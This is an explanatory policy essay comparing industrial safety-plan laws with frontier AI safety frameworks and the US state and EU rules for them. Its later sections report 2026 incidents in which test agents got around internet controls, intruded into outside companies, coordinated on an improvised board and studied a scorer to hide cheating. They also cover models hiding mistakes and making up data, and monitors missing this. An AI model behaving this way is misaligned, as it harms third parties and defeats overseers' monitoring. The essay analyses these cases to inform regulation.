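# Where industrial safety plan laws differ from frontier AI safety frameworks, and which of their lessons still apply

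## What do safety plan laws require in industry and in AI?

A safety plan law requires each firm to analyse the hazards of its own operations, write a plan to control them and follow that plan. Governments regulate chemical plants, offshore oil platforms, food factories, airlines and nuclear power stations at least partly in this way. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted broadly similar laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Comparable duties have applied in the European Union since August 2025.

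Safety plan laws for industry and for AI are only partly alike. A European firm that stores a large quantity of chlorine must send its plan to a public authority, which examines it and replies. A frontier developer in California posts its plan on its own website, and no agency is required to approve it.

### A chlorine store, step by step

Suppose a chemical plant stores 40 tonnes of chlorine as a liquid under pressure. If a pipe fails, the liquid boils into a toxic gas that is heavier than air and drifts along the ground towards people living downwind. In the EU, the plant falls under *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), usually called the Seveso Directive after the Italian town that a chemical plant contaminated with dioxin in 1976. The directive sorts sites into tiers by how many tonnes of each dangerous substance they hold. For chlorine, the lower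 tier starts at 10 tonnes and the upper tier, which carries the fullest duties, starts at 25, so this plant is an upper-tier site.

The operator begins by identifying hazards. Engineers check the installation pipe by pipe and work out what would happen if a hose tore loose while a tanker was unloading, if someone overfilled the vessel, or if moisture got in and corroded a valve. For each case they estimate how much gas would escape and how far it would travel. Similarly, according to the EPA's *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions Overview*, American firms must assess a worst-case release and some alternative ones, and set out the site's accidents over the past five years.

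The plan then sets limits: a maximum fill level, a pressure at which the relief valve opens, and a gas concentration at which a detector sounds the alarm and shuts the feed. Inspectors and operators can both read these numbers on a gauge. The tonnage that brings the site under the directive is a similar number. It is a hazard proxy, a quantity that stands in for danger and that somebody can measure before any accident.

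The written plan records the analysis, the limits and the names of the people responsible for them. An upper-tier operator writes a "safety report", in which it bears the burden of proving that it has identified the possible major accidents and taken the measures needed to prevent them. It must also show that the design and maintenance of its equipment are safe and reliable enough, and that it has an internal emergency plan. The report must give the authorities enough information to prepare their own emergency plan and to decide what anyone may build nearby.

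For a new site, the operator then submits the report to the authority a reasonable time before construction or operation starts. Officials examine it, tell the operator their conclusions, and can forbid the site to open. Once the site is running, inspectors check whether it matches the report, for example whether the alarm sounds and whether the hose tests in the logbook took place.

The last two parts are incident reporting and revision. The operator reports serious releases to the authority, and rewrites the plan at set intervals, after a major accident, and whenever new knowledge justifies it. That includes knowledge from near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the works wants to hold a larger stock of chlorine, the operator has to update the report before making the change. Management of change is the engineering term for the general duty to reassess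 hazards before altering a plant, process or system.

A safety plan regime has seven parts: hazard identification, limits, a written plan, submission, inspection, incident reporting and revision. They depend on one another. Without limits to check against, an inspector can confirm little more than that the plan exists. Incident reports don't improve a plan unless someone uses them to revise it, and a plan based on a poor list of hazards can pass every inspection and still fail to cover the accident that happens.

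### How other industries vary the pattern

Food producers use a system called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). The firm finds the steps in its process where control matters most, sets a measurable limit at each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and records every reading. It usually keeps the plan on site for inspectors instead of submitting it for approval.

The American chemical rules resemble the Seveso Directive but apply at lower thresholds. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) set a threshold for each listed substance, such as 2,500 pounds (a little over a tonne) for chlorine. The owner of a covered site submits a single *Risk Management Plan* (1996) to the government. A parallel set of workplace rules requires management of change.

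Britain rebuilt its offshore safety regime after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Each operator must now write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator must accept the safety case before the platform may operate.

In aviation, the plan is a safety management system, a standing routine in which staff report hazards, managers assess them and the company checks whether its fixes work. Airlines run this system in addition to the certificates that aircraft, carriers and crews need. In nuclear power, the operator's safety analysis is part of its application for an operating licence. Running a station without this licence is illegal, and the regulator can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it.

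### Why make firms write plans at all?

A legislature worried about chlorine has simpler options than a safety plan law. It could require a specific technology, such as double walls on every vessel. It could also limit a measured result, such as the concentration of chlorine at the site boundary, and let the firm decide how to meet the limit.

Rules that require a specific technology work well when sites are alike and officials know the best design. Rules that require a specific result work when someone can measure the result often enough to act on it. Major accidents fit neither case very well. Chemical plants differ a great deal, and the people who run one usually understand it better than any official does. A plant's record is also a poor guide to its safety, since it can go twenty years without a release while its valves corrode. The remaining option is to require firms to plan for and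 manage their risks, while leaving the technology and the numerical result open. Scholars call this management-based regulation.

The drawback of safety plan laws is that officials must judge an analysis written by people who know more than they do and who have an interest in its conclusions. A firm can also produce a thick plan and run the plant exactly as before. Partly for this reason, industrial safety plan laws are rarely the only rules a plant must follow. A chlorine vessel, for example, must still meet engineering codes for pressure equipment, whatever the safety report contains.

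The case for requiring safety plans applies fairly directly to AI, because techniques change quickly, developers understand their models better than any legislature does, and nobody wants to wait for a catastrophe to measure the result. In both fields, lawmakers also made compulsory a practice that firms had already developed for themselves. The EPA describes its chemical rule as an extension of existing industry codes and standards. The findings of California's 2025 law state that the major AI developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough.

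### What a frontier AI framework contains

That practice centres on the frontier AI framework, a document in which a developer explains how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its models. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed frameworks from five companies. The frameworks included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

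Most of these documents rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold is the ability to give substantial help to a person with modest training who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer runs evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. If the results come close to the threshold, the developer has to respond, perhaps by filtering dangerous answers, restricting who may use the model, guarding its trained parameters (the "weights") more closely, or withholding it.

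According to a template from the evaluation group METR (2025), a full framework should also include a process for identifying and analysing risks, a rule for deciding which risks are acceptable, estimates of when the company will reach its next threshold, standards for the evaluations, and monitoring after release.

A capability threshold corresponds to the highest fill level in the chlorine store. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes a weakness in how companies have used these thresholds. They have typically only compared test scores with them, which estimates what a model can do but not the risk. A chlorine operator who did the same would know the tonnage in the tank but not how likely a leak was or how many people lived downwind.

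### The three state laws

The AI laws to compare come from California, New York and Illinois. The Californian act is available as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* was amended in March 2026, and the comparison uses the amended version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) was signed by the governor in July 2026. Long passages of these laws are almost identical. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three as a common template.

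A developer's duties depend on how much computing power it uses and how much revenue it earns. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must write a framework. The others must publish a short report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the March amendment replaced New York's definition based on computing power with the revenue test, which narrowed the group with the heavier duties.

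All three statutes define the catastrophe in advance. They cover the risk that a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be a serious crime if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. This definition does part of the hazard identification for the company, but it excludes harm that builds up over thousands of small incidents, however large the total.

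A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework covering ten topics. Several concern the analysis: how the company sets and tests its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, and how it takes account of recognised standards. Others concern the organisation, including internal governance, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and updates to the framework. The remaining topics concern internal deployment, which is the company's own use of a model before or without public release. The company must describe how it reviews its assessments before using a model extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk that the model will get around the controls placed on it.

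The statutes don't set the level of any threshold or the strength of any safeguard. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, which is somewhat stricter but still a duty to describe.

The binding force comes mainly from the words "comply with". Once a company has written that it will halt at some threshold, it has a legal duty to halt there, and the state's attorney general can sue for a fine if it doesn't. A developer with a demanding framework therefore has more commitments it could be fined for breaking than a developer with a vague one, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to prefer the vague version. A chlorine operator has less to gain from vagueness, because an official who reads its report can find it inadequate.

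The three AI laws require developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions allowed for trade secrets, security and a few other reasons. None requires developers to file the framework for official review, although New York's new office may add a duty to submit it. State officials do receive incident reports and regular summaries of developers' risk assessments for internal deployment. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a "disclosure statement", but it covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, not the safety of its models.

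The statutes provide even less for inspection, and none gives an agency the right to enter a developer's premises or test its models. The closest substitute is Illinois's yearly independent audit, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers, which gives officials there at least one source of information besides the company's own documents.

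All three states require companies to report four kinds of incident, and California gives them longer to do so than the other two. Three of the four kinds require that harm has already occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to undermine monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Most near misses would therefore go unreported. Companies must also review their frameworks regularly and publish their reasons for any material change.

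### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's binding AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Code of Practice, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, sets out one way to meet these duties, but companies may choose another (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta declined to sign the code, citing harm to innovation in Europe, according to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025).

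Companies that do sign must do more than the American statutes require at nearly every step. They must consider four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. They must also search for other risks in a structured way. For the four specified risks, they set limits as "risk tiers", which must be measurable, refer to model capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories also estimate the probability and severity of harm, which addresses the complaint about test scores, although a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. They add a safety margin in case the tests understate what the model can do.

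Signatories also agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have found its risks acceptable by their own published or filed criteria. In the American states, a comparable rule binds a company only if its framework includes one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | With the AI Act duties of August 2025, for signatories |
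| Who must write one | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk |
| Harm in view | One incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same | Four specified risks, plus any others the company identifies |
| Who sets the limits | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, within rules on how to define tiers |
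| Who receives the framework | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; the auditor sees it all | The EU's AI Office, unredacted; the public may get a summary |
| Other regular documents for officials | Summaries of internal deployment risk | The same, plus a company disclosure statement | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | A report on each model |
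| Outside check | Framework describes any use of third parties | Same | Annual independent audit | Independent evaluators, with exceptions |

As of December 2026, California is the only American state where the duty to write and follow a framework is already in force. The European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

The United States and Europe also differ in whom they inform. In the United States, companies publish their frameworks on their websites, and state governments receive rather little beyond that. In Europe, the AI Office receives the full framework and a detailed Model Report for each model, but the public gets only summaries, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks.

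The Model Report is the closest equivalent in these laws to an offshore safety case. The developer has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe how it decided to proceed, and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. A state transparency report contains only summaries of the assessments and their results. A North Sea operator can't start up until the regulator accepts its safety case, but an AI developer only has to send the Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version first.

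## When does a difference between industries defeat a lesson?

A frontier developer differs from a chlorine works in more ways than anyone could list, and most of them don't matter. A chlorine works also has little in common with a fish cannery, yet American law makes both of them write safety plans. A difference defeats a lesson from industry only if it takes away something that the regime needs in order to work. Three questions help to settle whether it does:

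- Which working part of the regime needs the missing feature?
- Did all the industrial precedents have that feature, and if some lacked it, did they still work?
- Can something else do the same job?

None of the American AI laws requires officials to approve plans in advance. This could weaken the lessons of industrial plan laws, because approval checks a plan's quality, but some of those laws did not require it either. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes how Canadian regulators approved fish processors' plans before use, while American regulators read them only at inspections. A partial substitute for approval is certification by a state-authorised planner, which Massachusetts requires for the plans of firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals.

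The lack of advance approval therefore doesn't defeat the lesson by itself. It may weaken the lesson, though, because three years after the American seafood rule took effect, most processors' plans didn't meet its requirements.

### Is it enough that AI is software?

Critics of industrial comparisons often point out that AI is software. An inspector can read the gauge on a tank, but a model is a file of numbers that its developer can copy or alter overnight. On this view, limits, inspection and management of change only work for physical objects.

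Certified aircraft software is a good test of this objection because an error in it can bring down an airliner. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes one way for a manufacturer to satisfy the American aviation regulator. Engineers first assess how severe the consequences would be if a given aircraft function failed. That severity sets the software's level, with Level A for the most severe. The developer then writes a plan, follows it, meets every objective that the standard attaches to that level, and sends specified records to the certification office. Before changing approved software, the developer analyses what the change will affect and which checks to repeat.

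That covers hazard identification, a written plan, submission and management of change, with no tank or valve involved. The guidance also covers software that users can modify. So these parts of the regime can apply to software.

The aircraft rules do rely on knowing how the software will be used. The level depends on what the software does in a particular aircraft, and approval for one job doesn't automatically carry over to another. A developer who wants to reuse old code where failure would be more severe may first have to bring the code and its records up to a higher level. A general-purpose model has no fixed job from which to work out a level, and this is a more serious difference than the fact that it is software.

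### Assessing a model and assessing a use

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "downstream" for safety work that assesses a system in the place where it will operate, and "upstream" for work that assesses what a general-purpose model can do, largely apart from any particular use.

Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the controls include a limit on how much force it can use. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. An engineer would need to know where the robot will be used to choose between these controls.

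Identifying hazards and setting limits both require a known use, and nearly all the precedents had one. The car industry comes closest to an exception, because one of its standards lets engineers analyse a component apart from any particular vehicle. One of the three authors advised on an electric motor analysed this way. Some cars might have a motor for each wheel and others a single motor on the rear axle, and covering every arrangement proved harder than analysing an actual design.

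A developer who can't foresee every use of a model can partly make up for this by looking for specific catastrophes. Aircraft engineers keep a separate category, "particular risks", for failures whose effects spread far beyond the part that fails, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines. McDermid and colleagues tentatively put a model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks in this category. They suggest that national AI regulators could concentrate on such risks and leave a model that plans ships' voyages, for example, to a maritime regulator. The American statutes and the European code already take a similar approach by naming certain catastrophes in advance. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, supporters of rules for models also expect action at training and release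 to reduce the risks of later uses.

Test results are an imperfect substitute because they are hard to interpret without knowing how the model will be used. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. In the tests that McDermid and colleagues considered, attempts to get past a model's safeguards succeeded tens of per cent of the time. Whether that rate is unacceptable depends on what the model is doing and who could get hurt.

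*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes regulating the firm instead of the model, on the grounds that frontier AI changes too fast for thresholds based on a model's characteristics. The state laws partly do this, since each large developer writes a framework for the whole company. Aviation rules cover both the aircraft and the airline.

### Hard measurement is an argument for plans

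Some differences between the industries count in favour of laws that require safety plans. If Coglianese and Lazer are right, the common objection that nobody can yet measure the danger of an AI model as one measures chlorine applies mainly to laws that set measurable safety targets.

Judged by what rules cost the government to design and enforce, the case for a planning duty is strongest where firms vary and where results, and anything that closely tracks them, are expensive to measure. Chemical plants are an example. The variation can be from site to site, or from year to year as technology changes.

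American meat inspection had this problem. Inspectors relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture told plants to write and follow HACCP plans, and it supplemented the plans with tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. A plan regime can therefore use whatever measurements exist without depending on them entirely.

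In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) extend the argument to AI. AI tools differ in design, training data and use, and they change quickly, so a fixed rule would soon fail to fit them. Narrow tools are easier to regulate, since an AI-assisted car brake can be tested like any other brake. A general-purpose model has too many uses to test this way, and Coglianese and Crum think a duty to manage risk may often be the only practical option.

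The American workplace rules on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 sites, and Coglianese and Lazer's argument relies heavily on the variety among them. That argument fits AI imperfectly because only a handful of companies train frontier models. The case for AI therefore has to rest mainly on change over time and on the variety of uses. But having few firms also makes it more realistic for officials to read every plan, which is prohibitively expensive for thousands of sites.

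### Someone must be able to judge the plan

A duty to plan does little if nobody can tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer show why with a simple model. Before planning, a firm compares the cost of planning, *C*, with the net gain it expects from carrying out the plan, *E(M)*. After planning, it knows the actual gain, *M*. If *E(M)* is greater than *C* and *M* is positive, the firm plans and acts even if no law requires it to.

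If planning looks unprofitable but *M* would turn out positive, the law only has to require the planning. The Massachusetts toxics law is based on that theory. It doesn't require firms to carry out their plans, yet about 80% of the plants in one survey reported acting on at least some of what they had found.

Major hazards are harder because *M* is often negative, meaning the safety measure costs the firm more than it saves. The firm then has a financial reason to act only if the expected penalty for doing nothing exceeds that loss. The expected penalty depends partly on the chance that an official will notice. An official who can't judge plans will seldom notice a bad one, so the firm can write whichever plan is cheapest to follow.

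AI developers fit this description fairly well. Several published frameworks before any law required them, which suggests that they found planning worthwhile, but halting work on a profitable model would cost them money. Coglianese and Lazer warn that in such cases a duty to carry out the plan gives the firm a reason to hide awkward conclusions or avoid reaching them. The company lawyer who prefers a vague framework is responding to the same incentive.

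Judging a safety plan can be difficult even for a regulator with plenty of access. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant under its jurisdiction. According to a 2002 report by Congress's auditors, which Coglianese and Lazer cite, they could check whether a plant followed its HACCP plan but not whether the plan was well designed. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all their plans. When the department examined 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had an incomplete hazard analysis.

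Even so, *Salmonella* prevalence fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the rule took effect. These figures don't control for other causes, so they are only suggestive. Later studies that Coglianese and Crum cite also link planning laws to reductions in toxic air pollution and foodborne illness. A planning law with weak review may therefore still do some good.

The problem is probably worse for AI. Coglianese and Lazer observe that the conditions that keep officials from setting standards also make it hard for them to recognise good management. The meat inspectors lacked expertise in microbial contamination, even though that science was long established. A state attorney general would need people who can judge whether a developer's evaluations would have caught a dangerous ability, and few such people work outside AI companies.

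### How similar does a precedent have to be?

The three questions suit someone who wants to copy a working rule, but other uses of a precedent require less. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Each work had to engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, then followed up the reference lists.

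The works cover four problem areas: the early development and control of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last deals directly with safety plan laws, and it is a fairly recent addition.

Hatz reports that critics of the comparison say nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also harder to detect, develops faster and depends much more on private companies. Governments also agree less about its dangers than they did about those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

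Hatz finds that many of the works survive these objections because they don't propose to copy anything. Some use nuclear history as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, partly because it seemed to lock in American dominance. A similar AI proposal could fail for the same reason, even though AI models are very different from bombs. Other works borrow concepts such as deterrence, or cite old proposals to show that governments once took radical ideas seriously. Inspectors can't track software as they track uranium, so several authors suggest tracking advanced chips instead.

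This finding describes how scholars use the analogy and doesn't establish that their lessons are right. A work that found nothing to recommend for AI wouldn't have qualified for inclusion. Hatz also accepts that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification holds only if AI developers also adopt the techniques behind the record, and Feakins and colleagues think many have not been adopted. In established practice, engineers start the safety case early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. Frontier AI safety cases mostly argue that a model that has already been built is safe to release because tests have found no unacceptable danger. An aircraft engine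 is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument.

The criticism is persuasive, but it makes established practice sound more settled than it is. McDermid and colleagues, who include Habli, say that traditional safety engineering has itself focused more on the decision to deploy than on later updates. The two papers also differ over "risk cases", in which a separate team argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, while McDermid and colleagues see considerable merit in them for advanced AI.

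Feakins and colleagues don't expect everything to transfer either. They doubt that many of the quantitative methods will work on frontier models, but they think simpler tools could be useful, such as a hazard log, a running record of known dangers and what the developer has done about each. They also want the safety case to cover choices made before and during training, such as whether to change the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons. A developer has already made those choices by the time it runs its release tests, and reversing them may mean retraining the model.

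## What does the accident record for AI show so far?

Chemical engineers can draw on decades of explosions and leaks when they write a safety plan. Until 2026, AI developers had almost no comparable record for the dangers that frontier AI frameworks cover. Between July and September of that year, four leading developers disclosed that models under test had entered real outside systems. No known AI incident has come near the scale of catastrophe that the state laws describe, and sceptics conclude that AI has no incident base to plan from. The published investigations still show a fair amount about how AI systems fail, though very little about how often they do.

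### What an accident record is for

An accident record can reveal how failures happen, help estimate how often they happen, and test safety plans. The owner of a chlorine store who reads that a hose tore loose at another plant can check their own hoses of the same kind. If enough similar plants have run for enough years, engineers can estimate how often such hoses fail and decide whether one shut-off valve is enough. And if an accident happens that a plan had ruled out, the plan was wrong. A record may be good for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another.

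Serious accidents are too rare to do all this, so some industries also collect reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

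In 1976 NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send it confidential accounts of what nearly went wrong. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes identifying details before it publishes a report or alerts anyone to a hazard. The FAA generally waives its penalty for someone who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, although accidents and crimes don't qualify. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million.

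Even in this record, the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is. Reporting is voluntary, and NASA warns users about this limit. To calculate a rate, analysts need a count of flights and a complete count of events. They have both for airliner crashes, partly because a crash is hard to miss.

### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced its usual safeguards for the test to see what the models could do. The models ran as agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own using software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports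 that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

The news led Anthropic to search its records of 141,006 test runs. It found three intrusions, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. In August it found a fourth intrusion, in records that the first search had missed. Anthropic reported in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that it then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

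| Whose model | What it entered | How it reached the internet | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and several other services | Agents got round the controls | 21 July |
| Anthropic | Outside organisations, in four incidents | Misconfigured test environment | 30 July for three, September for the fourth |
| Anthropic, in a UK government test | Unauthorised actions on the live internet | Testers allowed access | 4 August |
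| Meta | One outside company | Misconfigured test environment | Early August |
| Google | Three outside companies | Misconfigured test environment | 18 September |

The British case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions it briefly.

Nobody is known to have died or been physically injured in any of these cases, so they were near misses rather than catastrophes, but they were still accidents for the organisations that lost credentials or data.

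### What investigators learned

Eight of the ten incidents in the table share one origin. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the test environments for Anthropic, Meta and Google and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular calling Meta's case the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it makes the eight intrusions look more like one organisational fault than eight separate ones.

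The cases resemble the Dulles crash in that several firms met the same hazard without warning one another. A reporting system like NASA's would have had little to pass on before late July, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection, but it could have helped afterwards. Irregular told Google about the three Gemini cases in late July, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), and Google confirmed them publicly only after a newspaper reported them in September.

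Separate investigations by two companies also suggest that models behave badly when a task has no legitimate solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board they had improvised from a file-storage system. In at least two of Anthropic's cases, the model attacked a real target after failing to reach its fictional one. A planner can respond by removing impossible tasks or giving the model an acceptable way to stop.

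The OpenAI investigation shows how easily a company can fix the wrong problem. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Press accounts often described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could hide their cheating from it, though OpenAI's version didn't check for that kind of cheating. Guarding the answers more closely would have left the main motive in place.

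Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents within weeks. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models' written reasoning treated the real internet as part of a simulation. It then re-ran its Mythos 5 model from several points in the worst incident, adding clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic described the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness. That explanation requires changes to how the company trains and monitors its models, in addition to the network fixes that the July one would have justified.

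Several of the companies' existing safeguards also performed poorly in these incidents. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp what it meant. They rebuilt the storage system, which happened to wipe the board, and let testing resume. By 8 July the agents had built another board. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alarm until 19 July, about a week after the worst of the attack. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. When Anthropic later ran some newer monitors on the transcripts, one type missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

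### What investigators couldn't establish

Nobody has shown where the behaviour came from. Anthropic searched its training for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and didn't find one. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its infrastructure rose during one training run, and it thinks training may have reinforced them. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a correlation within one run doesn't establish it.

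Outside investigators had limited access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days' work by three people at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The Decoder reports that, for a proper root-cause investigation, METR wants to search a model's training data for similar incidents and to test whether removing parts of that data changes the behaviour. Removing data would test a suspected cause, as an air crash investigator might, but it could be very expensive with a frontier model.

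Some simpler facts are also missing. OpenAI hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents, and Google hasn't named the model involved or the companies it entered. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued in a letter that Meta's disclosure raised fundamental questions about containment, the detection of unusual behaviour and who may authorise tests with weaker safeguards.

### The law didn't require most of these reports

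The state laws call the four kinds of reportable incident "critical safety incidents". Three involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from one of the catastrophic risks in the statutes, and loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer, which the laws define narrowly.

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the OpenAI attack fell outside California's law, the only one then in force. Nobody was hurt, so the categories that require a death or injury don't apply. The deception category comes closest, since the agents tampered with records of their own actions. But they were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and a company lawyer could argue that this isn't the same as subverting the developer's monitoring.

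California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer in California must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Signatories of the European code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not anyone has died.

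Incident reports in California go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but it doesn't have to include the cause. The office must restrict reports about internal use to staff who need the information.

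No official count exists yet. The first annual account of these incidents, the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, is due on 1 January 2027, and the state's register lists none as filed. Under the definition, the report could count zero incidents even though every intrusion described above took place.

Most of the present record therefore depends on companies choosing to disclose. In September OpenAI published six more cases, in which models hid mistakes or made up data (Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). It also introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, see California's law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and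 say the state still has to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. California's governor has proposed wider incident reporting, which the legislature would have to enact (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

### Why the record can't give frequencies

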